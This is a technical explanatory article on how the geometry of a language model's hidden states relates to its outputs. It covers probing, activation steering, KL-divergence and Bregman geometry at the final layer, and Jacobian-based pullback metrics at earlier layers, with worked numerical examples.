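# How the geometry of a language model's hidden states relates to its behaviour, and what a rigorous account would need

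## Hidden states, their geometry, and what counts as behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. In between, the network represents the text as vectors, long lists of numbers called hidden states or activations. Each vector gives the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the hidden states for a set of inputs form a cloud of points. The shape of this cloud, or representation geometry, often mirrors the subject of the text. For instance, the hidden states for the days of the week lie around a loop in calendar order. Researchers use this geometry to explain, predict and sometimes change what models do, though mostly without a proof that connects the geometry to the output. *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of language-model theory by Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026),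 calls the theoretical understanding of these systems "disproportionately nascent" compared with their engineering success.

Safety researchers want to link hidden states to behaviour because people who oversee a model through its actions and written reasoning may miss things. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) judged monitoring written reasoning to be promising but imperfect and possibly fragile. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties oversight relies on are weakening, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the British government's AI Security Institute. A dependable way to judge a model from its hidden states would give overseers another kind of evidence.

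### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, including Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied this model using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?"

Software first cuts the text into tokens, here roughly one per word and one for the question mark. Each token in the model's vocabulary has its own learned vector, the embedding, and the model looks these up. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives the sizes for Gaperon, a model of the Llama type: 4,096 numbers per vector and 32 layers. Every layer reads the vector at each position, computes two updates and adds them on:

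$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state of one token after layer $\ell$. The residual stream is the running sum that all the layers read from and add to.

The attention update brings in information from elsewhere in the prompt. A layer has several attention heads, and each head gives a weight to the current position and every earlier one, with the weights summing to one. The head multiplies the hidden states at those positions by a learned matrix and takes a weighted sum of the results. The vector at the question mark can therefore take in information about "four" and "Monday". The feed-forward update works on one position at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a kind of memory, in which one matrix compares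 the hidden state with a large set of learned patterns and a second adds a stored vector for each pattern, scaled by how strongly it matched.

Attention only looks backwards, so the last position is the only one with access to the whole prompt, and its vector determines the next token. After the last layer the model rescales this final hidden state to a standard size (layer normalisation). It then takes the dot product with the unembedding of each token in the vocabulary, that is, multiplies the two lists number by number and sums. The result is the token's raw score, or logit. The softmax function turns logits $z$ into probabilities:

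$$p(y) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{z_{y'}}}$$

Suppose Friday gets a logit of 4, Thursday and Saturday get 2.5 each, and every other token scores low enough to ignore. The exponentials are 54.6, 12.2 and 12.2, so Friday has a probability of about 0.69, and Thursday and Saturday have about 0.15 each. A sampling rule picks one token from this distribution, the software appends it to the text, and the computation runs again for the next token.

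A prediction can form well before the last layer. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained a separate correction for each layer of eight models to map its hidden state into a form the unembedding can read. With the correction, the model's eventual token ranked first at about 20% of positions in the earliest layers, and at 35% after roughly the first fifth of the layers. Without it, the unembedding almost never recovered this token until the last layers, at least in the two 32-billion-parameter models for which the paper plots the comparison. So the early layers hold predictive information, but in coordinates that the unembedding does not use.

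### Geometry in two dimensions

Suppose that a final hidden state had only two numbers instead of 4,096, so that we can picture it. The seven days of the week are equally spaced around a circle of radius 4, and each point represents the prompts whose correct answer is that day.

Distance is then the length of the straight line between two points, which is 3.5 for neighbouring days and 7.8 for Monday and Thursday. Angle compares directions from the centre, usually by its cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, and Monday and Thursday have one of −0.90. The circle itself is a curve. The path along it from Monday to Thursday is 10.8 long and passes through Tuesday and Wednesday, while the straight line passes close to the centre, where no day lies. In a real model the circle would lie in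 or near a plane inside the much larger space. Such a flat slice is called a subspace, and published pictures of these loops are projections onto one. Wurgaft and colleagues kept the 64 directions in which the hidden states varied most, and drew three of them.

We can connect the picture to the output by giving each day an unembedding of length 1 that points to its place on the circle, and ignoring normalisation. A hidden state at Friday's point then gives a logit of 4 for Friday, about 2.5 for Thursday and Saturday, and negative values for the other four days. These logits produce roughly the distribution computed above, in which the likely wrong answers are the days near Friday on the circle.

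The usual way of measuring distances and angles between hidden states needs some justification, though. If we stretch every hidden state tenfold in the horizontal direction and shrink every unembedding tenfold in the same direction, the circle becomes a long ellipse with different distances and angles, but all the dot products stay the same, and so does the model's output. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows more generally that training depends on these vectors only through the output probabilities, so it does not single out the usual way of measuring lengths and angles as the right one.

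The best-known claim about this geometry is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that high-level concepts, such as whether a text is in French or English, correspond to directions in the space of hidden states. It grew out of work on word vectors. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, on broadcast news and found that pairs of words in the same relation differ by nearly the same vector, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". On 8,000 grammatical analogies ("good" is to "better" as "rough" is to what?), their best vectors gave the right word almost 40% of the time, while guessing would be right a small fraction of a percent of the time. The name caught on after 2022, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*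 (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), and it now covers several different statements. The strong version is that all the features a network uses are directions, and the weekday loop is one of the counterexamples. The weak version is that some of them are, which is hard to refute because any counterexample can be excluded from the "some". Park and colleagues distinguish three further readings: that word pairs differing in one concept share a direction, that a linear classifier can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

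### Three things that go by the name of behaviour

In its narrowest sense, behaviour means the next-token probabilities. For the weekday prompt, Wurgaft and colleagues describe it with eight numbers, one for each day and one for all other tokens combined. This sense is the easiest to work with because one run of the model gives the numbers exactly, without anyone judging the output. But it covers only a small part of what a user sees. A chat assistant may well begin its answer with "Four days after", so "Friday" comes several tokens later and the first distribution has little to do with the days of the week.

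A response is a sequence of sampled tokens, and its probability is the product of each token's probability given everything before it. In principle, the next-token probabilities therefore determine the probability of every response, but there are far too many responses to check, since ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form $10^{50}$ different sequences. Researchers instead sample some responses and judge those. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes a case from Anthropic in which researchers found a pattern in the hidden states of Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and held it at ten times its original value. The model then mentioned the bridge where it otherwise would not have, and even described itself as the bridge. That change in behaviour would be hard to express as a shift in the probability of any single token.

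Behaviour also includes traits, such as truthfulness or sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy). A trait is a rate across many responses. For example, one measure of sycophancy is the share of conversations in which a model correctly says that four days after Monday is Friday, then changes its answer when the user says it is Thursday. This rate depends on the prompts and the scoring rule, and the same model can switch to the user's answer often on questions about dates but rarely on questions about politics.

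A result at one of these levels may not hold at another. An intervention that lowers the probability of "Friday" from 0.69 to 0.60 changes the next-token probabilities, but a model that always outputs its most probable token will still answer "Friday". A small change to an early token, however, can completely change the rest of a response.

### Four claims about the link

When a paper reports that geometry "matters" for behaviour, it may be making any of four claims, and they need different evidence.

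| Claim | For the weekday prompt | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance: the geometry resembles the behaviour | Days with nearby hidden states also have similar output probabilities | Matching distances in unmodified runs, closer than a baseline gives |
| Reading: the geometry reveals a property | The hidden state shows which day is the answer | A classifier that succeeds on fresh inputs, including ones that break accidental correlations |
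| Control: changing the geometry changes the behaviour | Moving the hidden state from Friday's place to Saturday's makes Saturday the likely answer | Interventions that have the predicted effect and leave unrelated outputs alone |
| Explanation: the geometry explains and predicts the behaviour | The loop accounts for answers to date questions that nobody has tried yet | Correct predictions for new inputs, made beforehand, that rival accounts do not match |

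None of the four is very informative unless it specifies the model, layer, feature and set of inputs, a requirement Lee and colleagues insist on. It should also specify the kind of behaviour.

Resemblance between hidden states and outputs is the easiest relation to establish. Wurgaft and colleagues grouped prompts by their answer and averaged the hidden states and the output distributions separately within each group. They then fitted a curve through each set of averages and compared distances along the two curves. For days of the week the correlation was 0.99, though over only 21 pairs of days. This does not show that the hidden states cause the outputs, because similar contexts for neighbouring days in the training text could alone shape both. The researchers treat the match as correlational and go on to intervene.

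Othello-GPT is a small transformer that learned the board game Othello from nothing but lists of moves. Researchers tested whether its hidden states contain the board position by training probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from hidden states. Linear probes trained to distinguish black discs from white ones were right only 62–75% of the time, but accuracy rose to 99% when they were trained to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's. The first probes had failed even though the information was there, so a failed probe is weak evidence of absence. A successful probe can also mislead. Yetman describes probes that separated true from false statements in a Llama model but did far worse, some of them below chance, on negated versions of the same statements. They had probably picked up something that only correlated with truth in the original data.

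Being able to read a property from a hidden state also doesn't show that the property affects the model's behaviour, because later layers may not use it. Lee and colleagues describe this as the difference between forming a representation and using it. To test use in Othello-GPT, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) added a vector to the hidden states that flipped one square from "yours" to "mine", and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. It matters that the moves changed in the expected way, because a large enough push in almost any direction will disturb a model's output somehow. A null result would have been weaker evidence because, as Yetman points out, networks often hold the same information in several places, so removing one copy may change nothing even if the model normally uses it.

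Explaining a behaviour requires still more evidence, and good performance alone is not enough. Othello-GPT still made legal moves 99.98% of the time after training on data that lacked a quarter of the game tree. This makes a memorised table of moves an unlikely mechanism, but several other mechanisms would fit that score. A successful intervention adds evidence but doesn't show how much of the behaviour the explanation covers. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game the model often computes its next move before it has computed the board, most likely because by then nearly every empty square is a legal move. The model does use the board geometry, but that geometry doesn't explain the late moves it computes before the board.

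## The final layer, where geometry fixes the next-token probabilities

The unembeddings are the same for every prompt, so anyone who has them can compute the next-token probabilities exactly from the final hidden state, or from any other vector put in its place. We can therefore measure how far apart two final hidden states are by how much the probabilities they produce differ.

### A distance taken from the output

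Let $h$ be the final hidden state after rescaling and $w_y$ the unembedding of token $y$. The softmax function then becomes

$$p_h(y) = e^{\,h\cdot w_y - A(h)}, \qquad A(h) = \log \sum_{y'} e^{\,h\cdot w_{y'}}$$

The log-normaliser $A(h)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It is convex in $h$, meaning that its graph never curves downwards.

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For each token we take the logarithm of its probability under the first distribution divided by its probability under the second, then average over tokens, weighted by the first distribution. For two softmax distributions the logarithm is

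$$\log \frac{p_h(y)}{p_{h'}(y)} = w_y\cdot(h-h') + A(h') - A(h)$$

Only $w_y$ depends on the token, so averaging just replaces it with the expected unembedding, $\phi(h) = \sum_y p_h(y)\,w_y$. This gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_h \,\|\, p_{h'}) = A(h') - A(h) - \phi(h)\cdot(h'-h)$$

Differentiating $A$ shows that $\phi(h)$ is also its gradient at $h$. The right-hand side is therefore the height of $A$ at $h'$ minus the height, also at $h'$, of the plane tangent to $A$ at $h$. Because $A$ is convex, this difference is a Bregman divergence. The identity is exact for any two vectors, however far apart. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove it line by line in *FishBack*, and Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, take the geometry given by this divergence as the natural one for the final layer.

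Suppose a model has only three tokens, "father", "mother" and "friend", with unembeddings (1,0), (0,1) and (0,0). The hidden state (0,0) gives each token a probability of one third, while (4,0) gives "father" 0.96 and the other two 0.02 each. The Euclidean distance between these states is 4 in either direction. The KL divergence is 1.60 from the first to the second but 0.92 from the second to the first, so it isn't symmetric as a distance must be.

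The function $\phi$ is called the dual map, and its values are a second set of coordinates for the same predictions. A hidden state that makes "father" nearly certain has an expected unembedding $\phi(h)$ close to (1,0). Since $\phi(h)$ is a weighted average of unembeddings, it always lies in the region they enclose, here a triangle, although $h$ itself can be anywhere in the plane.

Euclidean geometry is the special case in which the two sets of coordinates agree. Half the squared distance between two points is also a Bregman divergence, generated by the function $\tfrac12\|h\|^2$, whose gradient at $h$ is $h$. For the softmax, the two sets of coordinates differ. If we push $h$ steadily towards "father", $\phi(h)$ moves quickly while the prediction is uncertain, then almost stops near the corner of the triangle. In general, a straight path in one set of coordinates is curved in the other.

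### Equal steps with unequal effects

For a small step $\delta$ the bowl is nearly a parabola, and the divergence is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_h \,\|\, p_{h+\delta}) \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}_h(w)\,\delta$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}_h(w)$ is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings, weighted by the current token probabilities. This equals half the variance of the changes in the logits. As Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, a step that raises every logit by the same amount costs nothing, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits.

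In the three-token model, the state (3,3) gives "father" and "mother" probabilities of 0.49 each and "friend" 0.02. The steps (1,−1) and (1,1) from this state have the same length, 1.41, but different effects. The first changes the probabilities to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, with a divergence of 0.43. The second changes them to 0.50, 0.50 and 0.01, with a divergence of 0.009, because it raises the two leading logits equally and so shifts probability only from "friend", which had little to begin with. The effect of a step also depends on where it starts. Moving from (0,0) to (2,0) raises "father" from 0.33 to 0.79, while an equally long move from (6,0) to (8,0) raises it from 0.995 to 0.999.

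In real models too, the length of a change to the final hidden state is a poor guide to how much it alters the model's predictions. Entesari and colleagues added a separate vector to the final hidden state at every token of a response, choosing the vectors to raise the score from a reward model (a second network that rates responses). They tested this on 100 prompts with a 1.2-billion-parameter model and summed the divergence from its normal predictions over the tokens of each response. With no penalty on the vectors, their combined length was 475 and the divergence was 162. A penalty based on the covariance matrix cut the length by 28% and the divergence by 71%, to 47.5, without lowering the average reward. A rival method produced vectors more than five times as long as the unpenalised ones, but less than twice the divergence.

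Statisticians call this covariance matrix the Fisher information. It is better justified as a local measure than ordinary distance because, by Chentsov's theorem, it is the only one, up to an overall scale, that stays the same under every transformation that preserves statistical information. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) relies on this theorem and also measures how much each direction affects the output. In models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, a direction's effect fell roughly in inverse proportion to its rank between the 2nd and the 80th, so the 80th direction had about a fortieth of the effect of the 2nd. Picozzi first rescaled the space so that the unembeddings spread equally in every direction, so an uneven spread of unembeddings can't explain the result.

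### Two midpoints

The hidden state (2,0) favours "father", and (0,2) favours "mother". We can find a midpoint between them by averaging the two hidden states, or by averaging their expected unembeddings and finding the hidden state whose expected unembedding is that average.

| Point | Hidden state | Expected unembedding | "father" | "mother" | "friend" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First endpoint | (2, 0) | (0.79, 0.11) | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
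| Second endpoint | (0, 2) | (0.11, 0.79) | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary midpoint | (1, 1) | (0.42, 0.42) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Dual midpoint | (1.43, 1.43) | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.11 |

"Friend" has the same probability at both endpoints. The dual midpoint, which in this example averages the probabilities, gives "friend" that same probability, but the ordinary midpoint raises it by almost half. The ordinary midpoint averages the hidden states and therefore the logits, which is equivalent to multiplying each token's two probabilities, taking the square root and rescaling the results to sum to one. This penalises tokens that are likely at one endpoint and unlikely at the other, and raises the probability of tokens that are equally likely at both.

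The difference can be much larger. If the unembedding of "friend" is (0.6, 0.6) and the endpoints are (4, 0) and (0, 4), then "friend" has a probability of 0.17 at each endpoint. At the ordinary midpoint it becomes the most likely token, with a probability of 0.43. At the dual midpoint its probability is still 0.17.

Park and colleagues prove the general version. Among all hidden states, the ordinary midpoint is the one whose output distribution $p$ has the smallest average divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_i)$ to the two endpoint distributions $p_i$. This divergence is large when $p$ gives probability to something very unlikely under an endpoint, so the midpoint favours outcomes that both endpoints allow, like a logical AND. The dual midpoint minimises the average of $\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,p)$, which is large when $p$ gives little probability to something likely under an endpoint, so it covers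 outcomes that are likely under either, like an OR. In their language-model example, one context leads to "Paris" and the other to "Berlin". Halfway along the ordinary path, both names lose probability, while words that fit either context, such as "the" and "called", gain it. In a model that matches captions with images, a picture of a black-and-white dog is likewise much more probable halfway between "a black dog" and "a white dog" than at either end.

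The dual midpoint is an exact average of the probabilities only if some hidden state can produce that average. In the three-token model, some hidden state always can, because three probabilities that sum to one have two degrees of freedom and the hidden state has two numbers. The language model in these experiments has about 262,000 tokens but only a few thousand numbers per hidden state. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proved that if a softmax has too few dimensions for the variety of the language, it gives the wrong distribution in at least one context, whatever the rest of the network does.

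*Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (2023) uses the words "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" as a simple example. If their unembeddings form an exact parallelogram, the logits of "king" and "woman" always have the same sum as those of "queen" and "man". No hidden state can then give "king" and "woman" equal probabilities above one quarter. Suppose that only these four words are possible, and that one endpoint makes "king" nearly certain while the other makes "woman" nearly certain. The expected unembedding halfway between them is the centre of the parallelogram, so the dual midpoint gives each word a probability of one quarter. Half of the probability therefore goes to "queen" and "man", which were both unlikely at either endpoint. The dual midpoint is still the softmax distribution closest in KL divergence to the average of the two endpoint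 distributions, but it may not be very close.

### Steering with a probe

Steering means changing a hidden state to change the output. The usual method starts with a linear probe, a vector $\beta$ whose dot product with the hidden state gives, up to a constant, the log-odds of a concept, such as a female rather than a male word. It then adds a multiple of $\beta$ to the hidden state.

Park and colleagues object that this adds two different kinds of vector. A probe, like an unembedding, is multiplied with hidden states, so it belongs with the expected unembeddings. The tenfold stretch from the weekday example shows the problem, because the probe has to shrink along with the unembeddings to give the same readings. In the original three-token model, the probe for "mother" against "father" is (−1,1). Adding it to (2,0) gives (1,1), where the two words are equally likely. After a tenfold stretch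 along the first coordinate, the same method adds (−0.1,1) to (20,0), and "father" is still more likely, with probability 0.66 against 0.25 for "mother". The effect of steering therefore depends on the coordinates we use to describe the model.

Dual steering adds the probe to the expected unembedding instead:

$$\phi(h_{\text{new}}) = \phi(h_0) + t\,\beta$$

The hidden states at which the probe has a chosen value, $\beta\cdot h = c$, form a flat surface. The theorem behind dual steering is that if one state on this surface has the smallest divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p_{h_0}\,\|\,p_h)$ from the original prediction, dual steering leads to it. The proof uses the gradient of the divergence, which is $\phi(h) - \phi(h_0)$ because the divergence equals $A(h) - \phi(h_0)\cdot h$ plus a constant. At the minimum, this gradient has no component along the surface, so it must be parallel to $\beta$.

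In the three-token model, steering from (2,0) towards "mother" passes through the midpoints in the table above, so ordinary steering raises the probability of "friend" along the way, while dual steering doesn't change it.

A small total change does not by itself guarantee that the unrelated part of the prediction stays put. For this Park and colleagues need a further assumption, concept factorisation. They sort the vocabulary into pairs that differ only in the concept ("father" and "mother", "uncle" and "aunt") and neutral tokens such as "friend". The assumption is that the probability of a paired word is a product of two factors, one for the concept and one for everything else:

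$$p_h(\text{mother}) = P^W_h(\text{female})\,P^Z_h(\text{parent}), \qquad p_h(\text{friend}) = P^Z_h(\text{friend})$$

The divergence then splits into a concept part and an off-target part:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{h_0}\|p_h) = m_0\,\mathrm{KL}(P^W_{h_0}\|P^W_h) + \mathrm{KL}(P^Z_{h_0}\|P^Z_h)$$

Here $m_0$ is the total probability of the paired words before the intervention. If the probe is accurate, fixing the probe's value also fixes the first term, so minimising the total minimises the off-target change. Ordinary steering solves the corresponding problem with the divergences reversed, which weights the concept part by the probability of the paired words after the intervention. Moving probability away from the paired words can therefore reduce the sum, and Park and colleagues say this is why ordinary steering leaks probability to unrelated tokens.

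Factorisation is a demanding assumption. Wang and colleagues prove that it holds at a given hidden state only if all pairs have the same odds, so if "mother" is four times as likely as "father", "aunt" must be four times as likely as "uncle". The theorem requires factorisation at the start and at every point of the flat surface. This can hold exactly only if every pair differs by the same vector, since any two pairs with different difference vectors will have different odds at the start or somewhere on the surface. Word pairs in real models come close to this at best. A weaker version, in which the odds roughly agree near the path that steering takes, is more plausible and still gives an approximate result. Wang and colleagues show that agreement at the start doesn't guarantee agreement along the path, by constructing a path on which the odds agree only at the start.

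### What happened in two real models

Park and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-3-4B, Google's open-weight language model, with four concepts: three changes of verb form (to third-person, "-ing" or past) and a change from English to French. They compiled more than 300 word pairs with the help of another language model and collected final hidden states from the first 256 tokens of 10,000 web texts. For each concept, they kept the states whose top three predicted tokens all belonged to the same side of the word pairs and had a combined probability of at least 0.7. The probe was the difference between the two sides' averages, using either the hidden states or the expected unembeddings. They then used both methods to push held-out states until the concept's probability reached 0.9999.

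In one example, the text ends "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", and the likely next words include "maintain" and "operate". Dual steering moved their probability directly to "maintains" and "operates". Ordinary steering eventually did the same, but along the way it gave a good deal of probability to the word "to".

The second model was MetaCLIP-2, an image-and-caption model from Meta. Here a caption's vector serves as the hidden state and the image vectors serve as the unembeddings, so the softmax gives each image a probability of matching the caption. The experiments used photographs and computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, with up to 15 phrasings of a caption, such as "a photo of" and "a picture of". When the researchers used ordinary steering to move a caption about a cat towards "dog", a picture containing both animals became the most probable match partway along,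 as one would expect if the path raises the probability of whatever both endpoints share.

The researchers compared the two methods on the total probability of the paired items, the divergence of the off-target distribution, and changes in the ranking of off-target items. Their curves show that dual steering did better overall on all three measures, with either kind of probe. Ordinary steering sometimes preserved the off-target distribution well too, typically when nearly all the probability was already on the paired items and so was unlikely to shift to others. Even then, it could change the ranking of off-target items.

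The experiments only approximate the theorem's method, because expected unembeddings can't leave the region that the unembeddings enclose. In the three-token model, "father" starts with a probability of 0.79, so dual steering can't move more than that to "mother", and no hidden state corresponds to a larger step. In a real model, problems often arise at the first step. If only "father" and "uncle" have any real probability, the covariance matrix has almost no variance in the direction from "father" to "mother", and the equation for the next step has no usable solution. Park and colleagues therefore add a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix, take a short step and recompute. The first steps mostly spread the prediction over more tokens, and the path lines up with the probe only later. To reduce computation, they use only the 20,000 most likely tokens at each step.

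### Conditions on the exact result

The formula for the divergence needs no assumptions about concepts, but steering with it requires a good probe. The theorem assumes that hidden states with the same probe reading always give the concept the same probability, even when no text has produced those states. This assumption failed in the experiments, where hidden states produced by dual steering usually gave the concept a lower probability than hidden states from real text with the same probe reading. Dual steering still disturbed unrelated outputs less than ordinary steering did, but the proof doesn't guarantee this when the assumption fails. An earlier proposal, the causal inner product, aims to keep unrelated logit differences fixed, but the probabilities can still change because each one depends on all the logits.

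Interpolated and steered states may also be ones the network would never produce. The rescaling before the softmax gives every final hidden state nearly the same length, apart from a fixed factor for each coordinate, so the ordinary midpoint between two of them is too short for the network to have produced it. The softmax still assigns probabilities to this midpoint, and the geometry describes them correctly, but they aren't predictions for any possible prompt.

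The result also covers only one token at a time. For a whole response $y_1,\dots,y_T$, Entesari and colleagues write the divergence between the steered model $q$ and the original $p$ as a sum:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim q}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\big]$$

Each term is exact, but the average runs over the beginnings of responses that the steered model would write. Changing the third token therefore changes the contexts for all later tokens, and the final-layer geometry at the third token contains no information about their hidden states. Entesari and colleagues prove that summing the per-token covariance penalties gives the right slope for very small interventions on fixed-length responses, but they offer no such guarantee for large interventions.

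The most serious restriction is that the account covers only the final layer, while people who steer models nearly always intervene earlier. Park and colleagues leave intermediate layers to future work. The same covariance matrix is much less informative at those layers. In *Stream separation improves Bregman conditioning in transformers*, Kerce (2026) found that it had an effective rank of 8 in standard transformers with 516 numbers per hidden state, so a handful of directions accounted for most of the variation. Carrying the final-layer distance back to an earlier layer also requires knowing what the layers in between do to a change in the hidden state.

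## How later layers turn a change in a hidden state into a change in output

A change to the final hidden state passes through only the unembedding and the softmax. A change at layer 16 of 32 first passes through 16 more layers, which may amplify it, cancel it or carry it to other positions in the text. If the change is very small, a single matrix describes what these layers do to it.

### A long step that changes nothing

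Let $z(h)$ be the logits that the later layers compute from the hidden state $h$ of one token, with the rest of the prompt fixed. The Jacobian $J$ has a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each coordinate of $h$. Each entry is the rate at which one logit changes with one coordinate, so for a small step $\delta$

$$z(h+\delta) \approx z(h) + J\delta$$

The Jacobian across several layers combines the Jacobians of the single layers. If $h$ belongs to an earlier token, a change to it can affect the prediction only through attention. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) writes the effect as a sum over all the routes by which attention can carry the change to the last position.

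Suppose that an earlier hidden state in the three-token model has three numbers, $(a,b,c)$, and that the later layers turn it into the final hidden state $(a+c,\;b+c)$. The logits of "father", "mother" and "friend" are then $a+c$, $b+c$ and 0, and

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1\\ 0 & 1 & 1\\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

At (0,0,0) each token has a probability of one third. The step (1,0,0) raises the probability of "father" to 0.58. The step (100,100,−100) is 173 times as long but leaves every logit unchanged, because the fall in $c$ cancels the rises in $a$ and $b$. The null space of $J$ consists of all steps with $J\delta = 0$, here the multiples of (1,1,−1). Mudarisov and colleagues call these directions prediction-null, along with steps that raise every logit equally, since those don't change the softmax probabilities.

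Real models have few or no exactly null directions. Their Jacobians have far more rows than columns, so different steps can all have different effects. The rescaling before the unembedding discards the vector's length, which makes one direction almost exactly null (two in designs that also subtract the mean). But Wang and colleagues prove that going back through more layers adds no null directions as long as each layer's Jacobian is invertible. Their measurements suggest a large near-null space of directions with tiny but nonzero effects.

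### Distance measured by its effect on the output

Putting $J\delta$ into the final-layer formula for the divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_h \,\|\, p_{h+\delta}) \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} G\,\delta, \qquad G = J^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\big)J$$

where $p$ is the vector of token probabilities. At the final layer $J$ is the unembedding matrix, and $G$ is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings. At earlier layers researchers call $G$ the pullback metric, because it carries the output's measure of distance back to the hidden state. (In the weekday experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues pull back whole paths instead of small steps.) In the example at (0,0,0),

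$$G = \frac19\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 1\\ -1 & 2 & 1\\ 1 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the step (1,0,0) this predicts a divergence of 0.11, and the true value is 0.12. For any multiple of (1,1,−1) it predicts zero.

The approximation is very accurate for small steps in real networks. Picozzi tested it at three depths in 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.95 to 1.22.

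The metric is also extremely uneven across directions. Wang and colleagues measured its effective rank, roughly the number of directions that account for most of the effect. In GPT-2 Small, whose hidden states have 768 numbers, the median was 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B it was about 3 to 6 out of 4,096, though these figures come from an approximation that keeps only 50 directions. Mudarisov and colleagues also found that the effective rank grows with depth but stays far below the size of the hidden state. In their tests, a step along the most sensitive directions changed the prediction by orders of magnitude more than an equally long step along the others at almost every layer.

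These results concern how far the output moves from the model's prediction before the change. The probability of the word that actually comes next in a text can instead rise or fall in direct proportion to the step. Mudarisov and colleagues found that the simple slope predicted changes in this probability much better than $G$ did.

Using $G$ instead of ordinary distance makes a moderate difference to steering. Wang and colleagues ran the same steering procedure with and without $G$, pushing verbs towards another form until the new form reached a set probability. Without $G$, the median disturbance to unrelated words was 1.3 times as large in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 times in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 times in Qwen3-8B. The figures for the two larger models come from early and middle layers. At the deepest layer tested in each, the difference was not significant.

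### A different Jacobian for every prompt

The attention weights, the patterns that match in a feed-forward update and the rescaling all depend on the hidden states, so the same step can have different effects in different prompts. To show this in the example, we add a unit that contributes $\max(0,\,a-5)$ to the logit of "friend". At (0,0,0) the unit is off, so the Jacobian is unchanged. Another prompt might produce the hidden state (6,0,0), where the unit is on and the bottom row of $J$ becomes (1,0,0). There, the step (1,1,−1) raises the logit of "friend" by 1. The step (1,1,0) raises all three logits equally, so it leaves the probabilities unchanged at (6,0,0) but changes them at (0,0,0), and no step is prediction-null at both states.

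One response is to analyse a single input at a time. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) computes a separate linear map for each text, which stands in for the whole network on that text only, in models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", the map had very low rank, and its main directions corresponded to words about bridges and the Golden Gate.

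Another response is to average Jacobians over many prompts and positions. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) describes the Jacobian lens, which averages the Jacobian from an intermediate layer to the last one and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix. This gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary, which researchers interpret as a disposition to say that token. But averaging can hide an effect. If a step raises "father" in half the prompts and lowers it equally in the other half, the two effects cancel in the averaged Jacobian. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) computes 768 exact Jacobians, from 96 prompts, in each of four models to see how individual Jacobians differ from their average.

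Picozzi's experiments suggest that the metrics of different prompts have enough in common for an average to be useful. He learned each steering vector from four prompts, using $G$ averaged over four other reference prompts to limit side effects. On eight new prompts, the vectors shifted truthfulness or sycophancy in the intended direction on average in all 24 settings. They also disturbed continuations of the reference prompts 3 to 6 times less than vectors based on ordinary distance, and at least 2 times less than vectors whose metric came from the prompts they were learned from. However, the averaged metric came from the reference prompts too, so the comparison doesn't show how much the vectors would disturb unrelated prompts.

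### When the step is large

The extra unit also shows why a Jacobian can fail for large steps from a single prompt. From (0,0,0), the step (4,4,−4) still changes nothing. The step (10,10,−10) points in the same direction but switches the unit on, adding 5 to the logit of "friend" and raising its probability from 0.33 to 0.99. The Jacobian at the starting point does not capture this change because it contains only the slopes there.

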